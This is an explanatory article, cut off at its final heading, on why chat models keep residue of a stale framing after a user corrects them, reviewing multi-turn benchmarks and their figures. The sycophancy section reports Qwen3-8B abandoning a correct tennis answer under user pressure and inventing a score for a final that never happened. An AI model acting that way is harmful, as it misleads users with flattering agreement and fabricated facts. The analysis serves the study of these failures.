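# Why conversational AI fails to update its framing after a user corrects it

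## What it means for a correction to fail

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which take in a conversation as text and generate the next reply. People rarely put everything the model needs into their first message, so the model fills the gaps with guesses. When a guess is wrong, the user usually says so. Often the correction works, but sometimes the model acknowledges it, changes part of the answer, and leaves the rest based on the old guess.

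*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) described much of this. It reported that models make assumptions early, rely too heavily on their own previous answers, and do not recover once they go wrong. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the narrower question of what carries over into the answer after the user explicitly corrects the model.

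They give the example of a user who asks an assistant to help polish a memo "for tomorrow's review". The assistant takes "review" to mean a board meeting and writes for executives, with strategy up front, crisp requests and an optimistic tone. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem (a meeting where a team works out why something broke) and has to explain why a rollout failed. The assistant accepts this and adds root causes and mitigation steps. But the memo still presents the failure as a learning moment, the operational details are still vague, and the prose is still written to impress. The memo also still opens with strategy because the board draft did, whereas one written from scratch for the postmortem would probably open with what broke and when.

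### What the model receives at each turn

Part of the explanation is mechanical. OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as independent and stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from the request before. Developers produce the appearance of a continuous conversation by appending the model's previous output to its next input. Those who follow Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* do the same thing by default: they send the full history every time, with the earlier replies labelled as the assistant's. In the notation of Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, the input at turn $k$ is

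$$H_k = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1}, u_k)$$

where each $u$ is a user message and each $a$ is one of the model's own replies.

For the memo, the second input therefore consists of the request, the board-style draft and the correction. The correction is fifteen words long, while the draft it corrects might run to four hundred. The draft is included as ordinary text, and nothing marks the sentences that rest on a guess. OpenAI also lets some models receive their reasoning from earlier turns, which may contain the guess too.

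Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their servers, so the developer sends only the new message. This changes who keeps the transcript but probably little else. When developers chain responses together, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens (the word fragments that models process) as input.

A later message also cannot change how the model encoded an earlier one, because in the transformer architecture behind these models, the internal representation of a word depends only on the words up to that point. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models in dialogues that lead to a database query. They found that after a user changed a value, the old and new values both remained readable inside the model and continued to influence its output. They point out that the architecture doesn't prevent a model from working out the current value when it acts, so it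 explains why the old value remains available but not why the model uses it instead of the new one.

### Framings, corrections and residue

The *framing* is the model's working interpretation of what the user wants: the goal, the audience, the constraints and the assumed facts. Some papers call this the task state. A *correction* is a user message that makes part of the current framing invalid. Whether the model misread the user or the user changed their mind, the next answer should not rely on the invalid part.

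A *clarification* adds detail or settles an ambiguity. It is also a correction if the model had already guessed wrongly. The memo user is only explaining which review they meant, but for the assistant this changes the audience, purpose and tone. If the assistant had first asked "which review?", the same fifteen words would have been only a clarification, because there would have been no wrong guess to undo.

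*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) is a useful check on these definitions because it sorts messages by what the user does. After asking for a restaurant in New York, for example, a user can reveal a new detail (they are vegan), replace a value (Brooklyn instead of New York) or move to a different task. Replacing a value always invalidates something earlier in the conversation, while revealing that they are vegan does so only if the model has already made a conflicting suggestion, such as a steakhouse.

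A user can mention a change without making it. Chen and colleagues use a purchase calculation in which the user asks for four bags and then raises the possibility of two. If the user accepts the change, the correct total falls from $300 to $150. If the user rejects it, the total stays at $300, even though "two bags" now appears in the transcript. A model that always used the latest number would get the rejected case wrong. The correct total depends on the *active requirements*, which are those still in force after all the user's additions, replacements and withdrawals.

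Users' corrections tend to be short. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) classifies students' messages to ChatGPT and has a category for those that correct a misreading. One example is "no i mean without using boolean". The student says what to drop, and the model has to infer what else in the answer depended on it. A request like "write that in simpler words" belongs to another category because it asks for a new version without rejecting the model's reading.

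A *stale framing* is one that a correction has wholly or partly invalidated but that still influences the output. The words, content or structure it leaves in the final answer are *residue*, which Lin and colleagues call "old-hypothesis contamination". In the memo, the softened language and the order of the sections are both residue. A reader can see residue directly but has to infer the stale framing from it.

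### Forgetting and sycophancy

Two other failures can produce a similar-looking conversation.

A correction can fail through forgetting, when it is no longer in the model's input. Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens a single request can hold. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a chat interface can use a rolling window that drops the oldest material first, so a correction made early in a long session is among the first things to go. Another method is *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary. In the version Anthropic's *Compaction* describes, the system drops every message before the summary, so the model can't act on a correction that the summary leaves out.

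Forgetting does not explain the memo assistant's failure. The correction is short, explicit and the most recent thing in the input, and the assistant has just acknowledged it. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction. In forgetting, the evidence is missing from the effective context, whereas in their cases the evidence is present and the model fails to change the status of its earlier hypothesis. An engineer can often tell the two apart by looking at the exact text that the model received. A longer context window might fix forgetting, but it would not fix the memo.

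The other lookalike is sycophancy, excessive agreement with the user. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) describes a simulated user who insists that Alexander Zverev won the 2021 Australian Open. The model, Qwen3-8B, had correctly named Novak Djokovic, but it apologises, says Zverev won and supplies a score for a final that never took place. The apology reads much like the one the memo user might get. However, the tennis model gave up a correct answer, whereas the model in the memo case mostly kept a framing it should have changed.

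The difference is what the user has authority over. Nobody knows better than the user what the memo is for, but the user's opinion on who won a tennis match is just one piece of evidence, which may deserve some weight. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts as sycophancy only the extra movement towards a view that occurs because the view is the user's. It isolates this by comparing a model's estimates when nobody has expressed a view, when an unnamed third party holds the view, and when the user holds it. Training a model to resist pressure over facts could, in principle, make it worse at accepting corrections about purpose, and the reverse is just as easy to imagine.

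### The failure as a problem of probability

Lin and colleagues give the failure a probabilistic form. Let $z$ be one possible reading of the request and $D_t$ the dialogue up to turn $t$. Ideally the assistant holds a probability for every plausible reading, $p_t(z) = p(z \mid D_t)$, and keeps these spread out for as long as the request is ambiguous. When a clarification $c$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

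$$p_{t+1}(z) = \frac{p_t(z)\,\Pr(c \mid D_t, z)}{\sum_{z'} p_t(z')\,\Pr(c \mid D_t, z')}$$

In words: take how plausible each reading was, multiply it by how likely the user would be to send this message if that reading were right, and divide by the total over all the readings, so that the results add up to one. The contradicted reading, $z^-$, should end up with a probability near zero. In the failure, which they name *early posterior collapse*, the model behaves as if it had settled on $z^-$ before the ambiguity was resolved, and the clarification then fails to remove it:

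$$p_{\text{eff}}(z^- \mid D_t, c) > 0$$

Taken literally, this condition is too easy to meet, since Bayes' rule usually leaves a contradicted reading with a small probability. The sensible interpretation is that the reading's probability must remain well above what the correction warrants.

Suppose that only two readings of "review" are possible, board meeting and postmortem. All the numbers below are invented.

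| | Board reading before | Chance of this message if board | Chance of this message if postmortem | Board reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity kept open | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Early commitment | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Correction taken as extra detail | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

If the assistant keeps both readings open, the board reading scores 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006 and the postmortem reading scores 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. The board reading's share of the total is 0.0006 / 0.0806, or about 0.7 per cent, so the assistant can disregard it.

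Under early commitment, the assistant updates correctly but still puts the board reading at 83 per cent, because it started out almost certain. When the assistant takes the correction as extra detail, it starts open to either reading, but the message barely moves it because a board memo might well "explain why the rollout failed". Lin and colleagues define the failure as early commitment, but their description of models that patch an old answer with new material seems to fit the extra-detail case in the bottom row at least as well, and the resulting memo would look much the same in either case. The distinction matters in practice because asking "which review?" before drafting should help an assistant that commits too early, but would do much less for one that treats every correction as an addition.

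Nobody reads these probabilities off the model. The subscript in $p_{\text{eff}}$ stands for "effective", and Lin and colleagues mean by it the distribution that the model's behaviour implies. They infer it from residue, and they sketch a score for a final output $y$, where $z^+$ is the clarified reading and $\phi$ measures how strongly the output supports a given reading:

$$C(y; z^-, z^+) = \max\bigl(0,\ \phi(y, z^-) - \phi(y, z^+)\bigr)$$

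This formula would miss many cases. For example, a memo full of root causes but still structured for a board meeting could support the postmortem reading more strongly overall and so score zero. Lin and colleagues allow for such cases by also accepting any evaluator that detects traces of the old reading. Atwell and colleagues are similarly cautious about the word "belief", which they use to mean a probability that the model outputs when prompted, regardless of what produces it.

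Models can apparently do something close to Bayesian updating when the hypotheses are spelled out. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to the theorem when they revised their confidence in stated propositions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games were capable of roughly Bayesian updates, but that their updates became less Bayesian as play went on. It's hard to say how far either result applies to the memo, where nobody has written down the rival readings for the model to weigh.

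### When systems kept the readings in a table

Engineers used to build dialogue systems that recorded their framing of a conversation explicitly. *Dialogue state tracking* is the task of inferring the state of a conversation, such as the user's goal, from everything said so far. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Raux and Henderson, 2016) reviews a series of competitions in it. The approach grew up around spoken systems because speech recognition was unreliable. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reports that recognisers of the time got 15 to 30 per cent of words wrong in places like cars and public spaces, so a system that relied on its first interpretation was fragile. The systems it describes kept a probability distribution over all possible dialogue states and updated it by Bayesian inference after each user turn.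 When the user signalled a problem, the leading state lost probability and the system switched to another, without needing a special routine for backing out of a mistake.

Their update rule also contains a term that Lin and colleagues' version lacks:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \eta\, P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)$$

$b_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ at turn $t$, $a$ is the system's last action, $o$ is the latest input, and $\eta$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The sum allows for the possibility that the state, including the user's goal, has changed since the last turn. This suits a user who has changed their mind, rather than one the system misread. Allowing for change also reduces overconfidence. If an assistant gives the board reading a probability of exactly 1, no message can shift it under plain Bayes' rule. If the assistant instead allows a 5 per cent chance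 that the goal has switched to a postmortem, the probability falls to 0.95 before the assistant weighs the correction. With the invented figures from the top row of the table, the correction then lowers it to about 0.09.

All this worked because the possible goals were fixed in advance. In Young and colleagues' example of a tourist information service, the system fills slots for the type of venue, the kind of food and the area of town. Even so, a moderately sized system could have more than ten billion states, so engineers had to approximate, for instance by tracking only the few most likely states or by treating the slots more or less separately.

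An open-ended request has no such list. Lin and colleagues point out that the thing in doubt may be a tone, a planning constraint or the interface of a piece of code. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) makes the related criticism that slot-based tracking was not designed for open-ended entities and shifting constraints. Mistakes are also harder to undo in an open-ended request. When a diner switches from Italian to Thai, a slot-based system replaces one value and uses the new one in its next search. The board-meeting framing is spread across the first draft's headings, paragraph order, choice of verbs and omissions. And as Dokme and Heck note, a general-purpose chat model acts directly on the dialogue history without exposing the kind of state a slot-based system keeps, so a developer has no "board meeting" entry to delete.

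## Measuring the loss when a request changes over several turns

Researchers can't read a chat model's framing directly, so they usually measure how much worse the final answer gets when a request changes over several turns. They choose a task that a program can mark, such as a maths problem with one right answer or a Python function with a set of tests. They give the model the full task in one message, which is the *single-turn control*, and record its score. Then they deliver the same task over several messages and compare the score of the final answer with the control. Both versions use the same model, final task and grader, so a lower score in the conversation can't be due to a harder task.

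Without that pairing, the numbers are hard to interpret. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests agents on an opening request and two follow-ups, and agents score 2 to 16 points higher on the opening request than on the second follow-up. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, drops from 74.7 to 68.6 per cent. But the follow-ups are different requests and might be harder. The judge also doesn't see the tool results from earlier requests, so it can't always trace the information the agent reuses. Some of the six-point drop may be due to the earlier turns, but the design can't show how much.

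### Splitting one request into pieces

Laban and colleagues ran the paired test on a large scale in May 2025. In one of their maths problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the conversation version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours (60 ÷ 20). The correct answer is five hours, because Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour and so gains only 12.

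The researchers call each piece a shard. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and releases at most one shard per turn. On tasks with a right answer, the grader marks every complete answer the model offers, and the conversation ends when one is correct or the shards run out. This rule favours the conversation because the model may get several attempts instead of one.

Splitting a request also means rewording it, which might lose some information, so Laban and colleagues added another control that lists all the shards as bullet points in a single message. On the list, their 15 models scored 95.1 per cent of what they scored on the original wording, so rewording explains little of the loss. When the same shards arrived one at a time, performance fell by an average of 39 per cent across six tasks: Python functions, database queries, tool calls, maths, captions for tables, and summaries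 of document collections. This is a relative drop, and its size varied widely. GPT-4.1 lost about half its score on database queries (93.0 to 46.0) but less than a quarter on maths (91.7 to 70.7).

They also ran each conversation ten times. Scores at the 90th percentile fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to around 50 points. The typical model could often still solve the split task, but not reliably. Setting randomness to zero still left a gap of about 30 points in the two models they tried. An evaluator who runs each conversation only once could easily mistake a lucky run for evidence that the model is robust.

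Early answers seem to be part of the problem. On code and maths, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that a premature answer contains wrong assumptions, which conflict with what the user says later. This is plausible, but they sorted the conversations afterwards and did not make any model wait, so the conversations with late answers may have differed in other ways. On the other four tasks, the models nearly always answered at once, so there was nothing to compare.

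Even correct programs were on average 27 per cent longer when written over several turns than in the single-turn control. Laban and colleagues attribute this "answer bloat" to models building on earlier attempts without removing the assumptions in them.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the loss, and finer splits made little further difference. But when the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, both models translated it about as well as when they had the whole text. Each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translations intact, whereas in the memo example, learning that the review is a postmortem changes nearly everything already written.

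Users in this experiment only add information with each shard and never change an earlier requirement. The 39 per cent therefore measures the loss from receiving a request in pieces, including the loss caused by the model's own bad guesses. It doesn't measure what happens when a user explicitly replaces one requirement with another.

### Changing the request and keeping the answer key

Testing how well a model handles a changing request is difficult because a change to the task usually invalidates the answer key. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, by Tack, Laban and Neville (July 2026), avoids this by building the conversation backwards. The user's final task is always the original benchmark problem, and the researchers invent a history that leads up to it.

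One of their search questions asks for the name of an ancient village in a historic landmark that dates to A.D. 1350. For a revision, a model writes a plausible wrong value, such as A.D. 1400, which the user gives first and later corrects. For a switch, it writes a related question that the user might have asked beforehand, such as how long the landmark's trail is. A third kind of message, a reveal, only gives a detail of the original problem. By the final turn, all the original details apply again, so the original grader can mark the answer. The researchers also had a model solve the final problem with and without the details invented for earlier tasks, and discarded cases where those details changed the answer.

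The main test uses two reveals, two revisions and two switches over seven turns. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT 5.5 falls from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent. The breakdown by type of change is more informative. These are GPT 5.5's scores in per cent:

| What happens in the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
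| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

With revisions alone, GPT 5.5 scored two to four points lower on three of the tasks and higher on the fourth. The samples are small (200 maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 searches and 50 software repairs), so each of these differences amounts to two to four problems. Two clearly announced changes of value apparently lower a strong model's score only slightly, and perhaps not at all.

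Switches lowered scores the most in maths and database queries, by 11.5 and 15 points respectively. Tack and colleagues describe switches as consistently the hardest type of change, but GPT 5.5's search scores fell 3 points after two switches and 19 after two reveals.

On software repair, the scores of GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all fell to zero. Tack and colleagues explain that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching the code. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 a limit of 200, and DeepSeek's score didn't change. Running out of tool calls is a failure for a coding agent, but a zero that results from it is almost no evidence of which version of the request the agent was following.

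### Knowing the current request and acting on it

A model might fail after a change because it misidentifies what the user now wants, or because it identifies it correctly and still produces the wrong answer. To separate these causes, Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 state the user's current intent at the end of each turn on the maths problems. It was right 98 per cent of the time after one revision, 96 per cent after two revisions, 89 per cent after one switch and 82 per cent after two switches.

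The same model's final answers were 96.5 per cent correct with two revisions and 87.0 per cent correct with two switches. These figures are close enough to the tracking results to suggest that much of the loss on easy maths comes from losing track of the task. Both sets of figures are averages, though, and don't show that the same conversations failed on both measures. The tracking test also covers only one model and one subject.

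A different experiment suggests that knowing the request isn't always enough. For GPT 5.5 on database queries, the simulator added a correct and complete statement of the current request to each later user message. One example asks for customers who are female, born before 1950 and from the Sokolov district. With two switches, this raised the score from 65 to 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the single-turn control. The remaining five-point gap on 100 queries is weak evidence by itself, but every combination of changes tested stayed below 80 per cent.

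Laban and colleagues had found a larger shortfall in an older model. When the user repeated all the shards in a final message, GPT-4o improved from 59.1 to 76.6, still well short of the 93.0 it scored when it received the task in one message. In both experiments, the model's input still includes the earlier conversation, with its own wrong answers, and this seems to do some harm even when the input also includes a correct statement of the request.

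Length alone doesn't seem to explain the loss. GPT 5.1 scored 98.0 per cent on the maths problems in one message and 87.0 per cent over four turns with one change of each type. It scored 87.5 per cent with three more turns that only repeated earlier messages, but 82.0 per cent when those three turns made further changes instead. Reasoning didn't help on the full seven-turn version, where GPT 5.1 scored 82.0 per cent with it and 83.0 per cent without it.

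### Replaced values and withdrawn constraints

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, treats a request as a set of goals that the user can add to, delete from or replace. It puts two kinds of stale information into the conversation. A *variant* is a plausible value that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language. A *decoy* is a plausible constraint that the user later withdraws. The researchers keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict.

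At the end, the simulated user asks for the final answer without summarising what is still in force. The headline measure is the share of tasks that get full marks, and the *intent-drift gap* is the difference between the two conditions:

$$\text{gap} = \text{share with full marks in one message} - \text{share with full marks in the changing dialogue}$$

On the hardest dialogues, Claude Opus 4.7 drops from 74 fully correct answers out of 125 tasks (0.592) to 23 (0.184). This is a gap of 0.408, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.304 to 0.512. The other seven models have gaps between 0.344 and 0.448.

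The low starting score of 0.592 is mostly due to the marking. Of the 125 tasks, 42 are captions and summaries marked on a sliding scale, where full marks are very rare. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of them in either condition. On the other 83 tasks, its score falls from 79 to 33 between the two conditions, or from 95 to 40 per cent, which is a larger drop than the published gap of 0.368.

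These are long conversations. In a larger set of tasks that the researchers used to calibrate the difficulty, the dialogues averaged 13 turns at the easy level and 37 at the hard level. To check whether length explains the loss, Zhang and colleagues built a control with the same number of turns and similar amounts of user text. The user states the final request in the first message and then just confirms that nothing has changed. They ran it on one model, Qwen3.5-122B, and these are its average scores, including partial credit:

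| Task | One message | Same number of turns, no changes | Dialogue with changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Database queries | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.571 |
| Tool calls | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| Maths | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Captions for tables | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.219 |
| Summaries | 0.294 | 0.321 | 0.188 |
| All 125 tasks | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.469 |

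Overall, the extra turns lower performance by 0.044, and the dialogue with changes lowers it by a further 0.265. Maths is the exception, because performance there falls just as far in the control as in the dialogue with changes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model committing to an answer too early. Tack and colleagues found no such effect when they padded maths conversations with repeats, but they used a different model and only seven turns.

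The control rules out length as the main cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the stale values. In the control, the user gives the whole request at the start, whereas in the changing dialogue the user builds it up through a series of edits. Some of the 0.265 loss therefore probably comes from receiving the request in pieces, an effect Laban and colleagues had already shown to be large.

Some failures have causes other than stale framing. Zhang and colleagues looked at individual conversations and found that models often correctly left deleted goals out of the final answer. In tool calls, a common mistake after a replacement was to put the new value in the wrong slot, so the model had registered the change but applied it incorrectly.

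Qwen3.5-122B averages 0.240 on the medium dialogues in the paper's comparison across models but 0.367 in its comparison of repair methods, so it is safer to compare scores within a single table.

IntentFlux also shows that a simulated user who restates the final request at the end of a conversation can hide the failure that the benchmark is supposed to detect. On 100 tasks in simulated delivery, shop and travel services, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 when the request never changed and 0.594 when it did. When the user restated the final request while wrapping up, the model scored 0.720, and the loss disappeared. The share of tasks with full marks was 0.190 in all three versions, so the loss was only in partial credit.

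Giving the model the true final request didn't solve the problem on every test set. On the main one, it raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.549, still far below 0.778. StateForge, the researchers' system for working out the current request automatically, reached 0.467.

### Why the estimates disagree

Two revisions lower GPT 5.5's score by a few points, while most models lose more than half of their fully correct answers on the hardest IntentFlux dialogues. Much of this difference probably comes from which conditions the researchers compare. Tack and colleagues can isolate the effect of revisions. The intent-drift gap compares a single message with a conversation that both splits the request across turns and changes it. Intent-Eval, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues that includes the bag-purchase example, measures the two effects separately. Splitting a task across turns lowers its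 eight models' scores by an average of 36.3 points, and one accepted revision lowers them by another 5.55.

This doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 loses 30 points on maths in Intent-Eval when requests are split, while GPT 5.5 loses only 3 points with two reveals on problems from the same source, GSM8K. The two results differ in both the model and the number of pieces. GPT-4o did about as badly with two pieces as with eight, which is evidence against the more obvious explanation, the number of pieces.

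The number of changes also matters. Accuracy in Tack and colleagues' maths test fell steadily as they added changes of any type. In IntentFlux, the hard dialogues in the calibration set average 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn constraints, compared with 0.95 and 0.61 in the easy ones. But even the easy dialogues produce gaps of 0.192 to 0.304, so the number of changes can't fully explain the gaps.

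Conversations also differ in how clearly the user signals the change. Tack and colleagues' revisions open with phrases like "Wait, I need to correct that" and replace a single value. At the other extreme, the user never announces a change. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginner who wants an Excel sheet to track inventory. Over several turns the user adds barcode scanning, a link to the payment system, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting, and then asks for a schedule to build it all in a couple of months. The right response is to point out that this has become a large software project and the schedule won't work. In the example, the model identifies the complexity but writes the schedule anyway.

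*TurnFlow* tested nine models on 490 multi-turn scenarios, and each model passed between 43 and 60 per cent of them. The models did well at keeping track of requirements that the user had updated, but much worse when they had to detect, without being told, that the original plan no longer made sense. *TurnFlow* compares types of conversation with each other and has no single-message version, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation. Its results suggest that success with explicit changes, such as "change 7 pm to 8 pm", is a poor predictor of success with changes the user leaves implicit.

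The loss also depends on the task. As Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash more stale information, its score on one set of coding problems fell from 0.582 to 0.273, while its score on tool calls rose slightly. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) applied the split-request test to question answering and found a relative drop of 17 per cent across ten models working without access to documents, less than half the drop Laban and colleagues reported. This roughly fits Laban and colleagues' suggestion that the loss is greatest when each new detail changes the whole answer.

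If that suggestion is right, the small loss from revisions shouldn't be very reassuring about cases like the memo. The benchmark revisions replace a number, a date or a search filter. The memo user's correction is only one short sentence, but it is more like a switch of task because it affects so much of the draft.

### Newer models and real users

Most tests of models from late 2026 don't measure the loss when a request changes over several turns. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 72 software bugs and a simulated user who comments after each attempt. The comments follow patterns from 20,859 real coding sessions, so they may be vague or suggest a wrong cause. Claude Fable 5.1 fixes the most bugs in one turn (31.9 per cent), and GPT-6-Astra fixes the most by the eighth turn (81.9 per cent). Claude Opus 5 leads on a score that rewards finishing in fewer turns.

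Success rises with the number of turns here because each turn brings new information and another attempt. There could still be a conversational loss, since an agent that received all the same information at the start might do better. UserSWE doesn't include that comparison. It does show that the ranking of agents depends on how many turns they get, so a developer can't choose a model for interactive work from its single-turn score.

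A rising success rate can also hide losses between turns. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight turns of changing requirements on 542 programming tasks. Depending on the model, 40 to 73 per cent of tasks lost behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. This is nearly the opposite of a stale framing, because the model drops something the user still wants. Both problems lower the final score, and only inspecting the code would show which one occurred.

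There is less evidence from real users, but it suggests that corrections are common. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched logs of people working with AI agents for words that signal a correction and found them in 38.7 per cent of sessions with more than one user turn. The largest category was lost context, with about 7,000 corrections, followed by a wrong approach, with about 2,100. Word matching is a crude method, and the counts don't show whether the agent recovered afterwards.

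*MonitrLLM* (2026) asked people to report on their own conversations. They reported a failure in 30.0 per cent of conversations with follow-up messages and 12.0 per cent of those without. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user turns, compared with 3.1 for successful ones. The follow-ups might have caused some of the failures, but people also write follow-ups because the first answer was bad. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't have the same people try the same tasks with a single complete message.

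## Testing whether the old framing remains in the answer

A model can fail a changed task for reasons unrelated to the old framing, such as running out of tool calls, putting the new value in the wrong slot or making an arithmetic mistake. To test whether the old framing is responsible, an evaluator needs a task where that framing would have recognisable effects on the answer. The evaluator gives the model the old framing, corrects it, and looks for those effects in the final output.

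In the purchase calculation from Intent-Eval, each bag holds 50 pounds of onions at $1.50 a pound, so four bags cost $300 and two cost $150. After the user changes the order from four bags to two, an accuracy score counts answers of $300 and $75 as the same error, but $300 suggests that the model is still using four bags, while $75 is probably just a wrong calculation.

### Planting a marker

Few requests contain a number that is so easy to check, so evaluators often add a marker of their own. In *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026), the user asks a coding assistant to include an extra, empty helper function, such as `audit_log`, and later withdraws the request. A program then parses the final code and checks whether the function is still there. No ordinary solution needs the function, so its presence is hard to explain except by the withdrawn request.

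Parsing the code is better than searching the text, because a search would also match a harmless comment about the removal of `audit_log`. Zhu found that models sometimes still defined the function right beside a comment about its removal.

The benchmark has 67 Python tasks in which the user asks for several helper functions and then withdraws one. When unrelated turns came before the withdrawal, Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1 per cent of cases with two helpers, 23.8 per cent with five and 40.3 per cent with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never did so in about 600 runs each.

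The stronger models might still handle the memo badly. The scripts contain only user messages, so the conversation has no earlier answer from the model that includes the unwanted function. An empty function is also easy to leave out, whereas the board-meeting framing affects most of the memo.

Some markers of the old framing appear by chance. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tests formatting rules that the user adds and later withdraws, including a ban on the word "very". Without any such rule, about 95 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers avoided the word anyway, so its absence doesn't show that the model is still obeying the ban. Varshney and Yadav measured how often ordinary answers satisfied each rule, and counted a withdrawn rule as still active only if that rate was at most 10 per cent. The rate for writing everything in capitals is well below that limit.

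An evaluator can also use a marker that sometimes appears by chance, as long as there is a baseline to subtract. If $m$ is the marker, then

$$\text{excess residue} = \Pr(m \mid \text{old reading, then correction}) - \Pr(m \mid \text{final task in one message})$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of the corrected memos open with strategy, but so do 10 per cent of memos written for a postmortem from the start. The excess is then 20 percentage points, and reporting 30 per cent would exaggerate the problem.

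### Residue in writing, planning and coding

Lin and colleagues look for traces of the old framing in tasks that more closely resemble the memo. Each task opens with a request that has several plausible readings, and a later message settles which one the user meant. The request might leave open the audience of a text, the budget for a plan or the interface of a piece of code. A judge model then scores the final answer for words, content or structure that belong to the rejected reading. Lin and colleagues test Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their main set has 290 generated tasks.

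One experiment presents the same information in three orders. These are the results in per cent:

| Order | Pro: success | Flash: success | Pro: stated constraints met | Flash: stated constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full request at once | 54.2 | 62.3 | 74.3 | 77.9 |
| Clarification first | 50.0 | 55.4 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8 | 45.7 | 74.1 | 71.8 |

Pro's success rate is 11.4 points lower when it receives the ambiguous request first and the clarification second than when it receives the full request at once, but some of this drop probably comes from receiving the request in pieces. Comparing the two orders is fairer, because the request is split in both. Success is 7.2 points lower for Pro and 9.7 points lower for Flash when the ambiguous request comes first than when the clarification does.

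Pro met the stated constraints almost equally often in all three orders, so its answers must have become worse in ways the constraints didn't cover. This is consistent with the old framing remaining in the answers. However, residue didn't rise consistently for both models as success fell, which is some evidence against that explanation.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other effects of message order. A preference for the latest message seems unlikely to be the cause, because it should help when the correction comes last. But a model might give too much weight to the first message without having settled on a particular reading of it.

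Results varied greatly by type of task. In the table below, the success and residue figures come from conversations in which the ambiguous request came first. The last two columns come from a separate experiment on whether models acknowledge a correction and whether they change their answer.

| Task | Success (%) | Residue score | Acknowledged (%) | Revised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3 | 0.125 | 84.0 | 94.3 |
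| Planning | 37.5 | 0.141 | 96.4 | 93.3 |
| Coding | 24.4 | 0.256 | 93.5 | 86.4 |

Residue in code is about twice as high as in writing. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption in a program becomes part of its interfaces, data formats and control flow, where a local edit can't remove it. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because the judge detects an outdated function signature more easily than a leftover tone. However, Lin and colleagues consider structural residue in code especially hard to measure.

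A single answer can have a residue score of 2 or more, so the average score isn't a percentage. If the judge gives only whole numbers, an average of 0.256 means that it found residue in at most 25.6 per cent of the coding answers. But 75.6 per cent failed, so at least half of all the coding answers must have failed without any detected residue. Some of these may have contained residue that the judge missed, and others probably failed just because the code was bad.

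Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge is a weakness because it is also one of the two models under test and might fail to detect habits it shares with the answers it grades. Both models also belong to the same family, and Lin and colleagues call for replication with other model families and human evaluators. For evidence about the cause, they rely more on small trials in which they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions.

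### Acknowledging, remembering and revising

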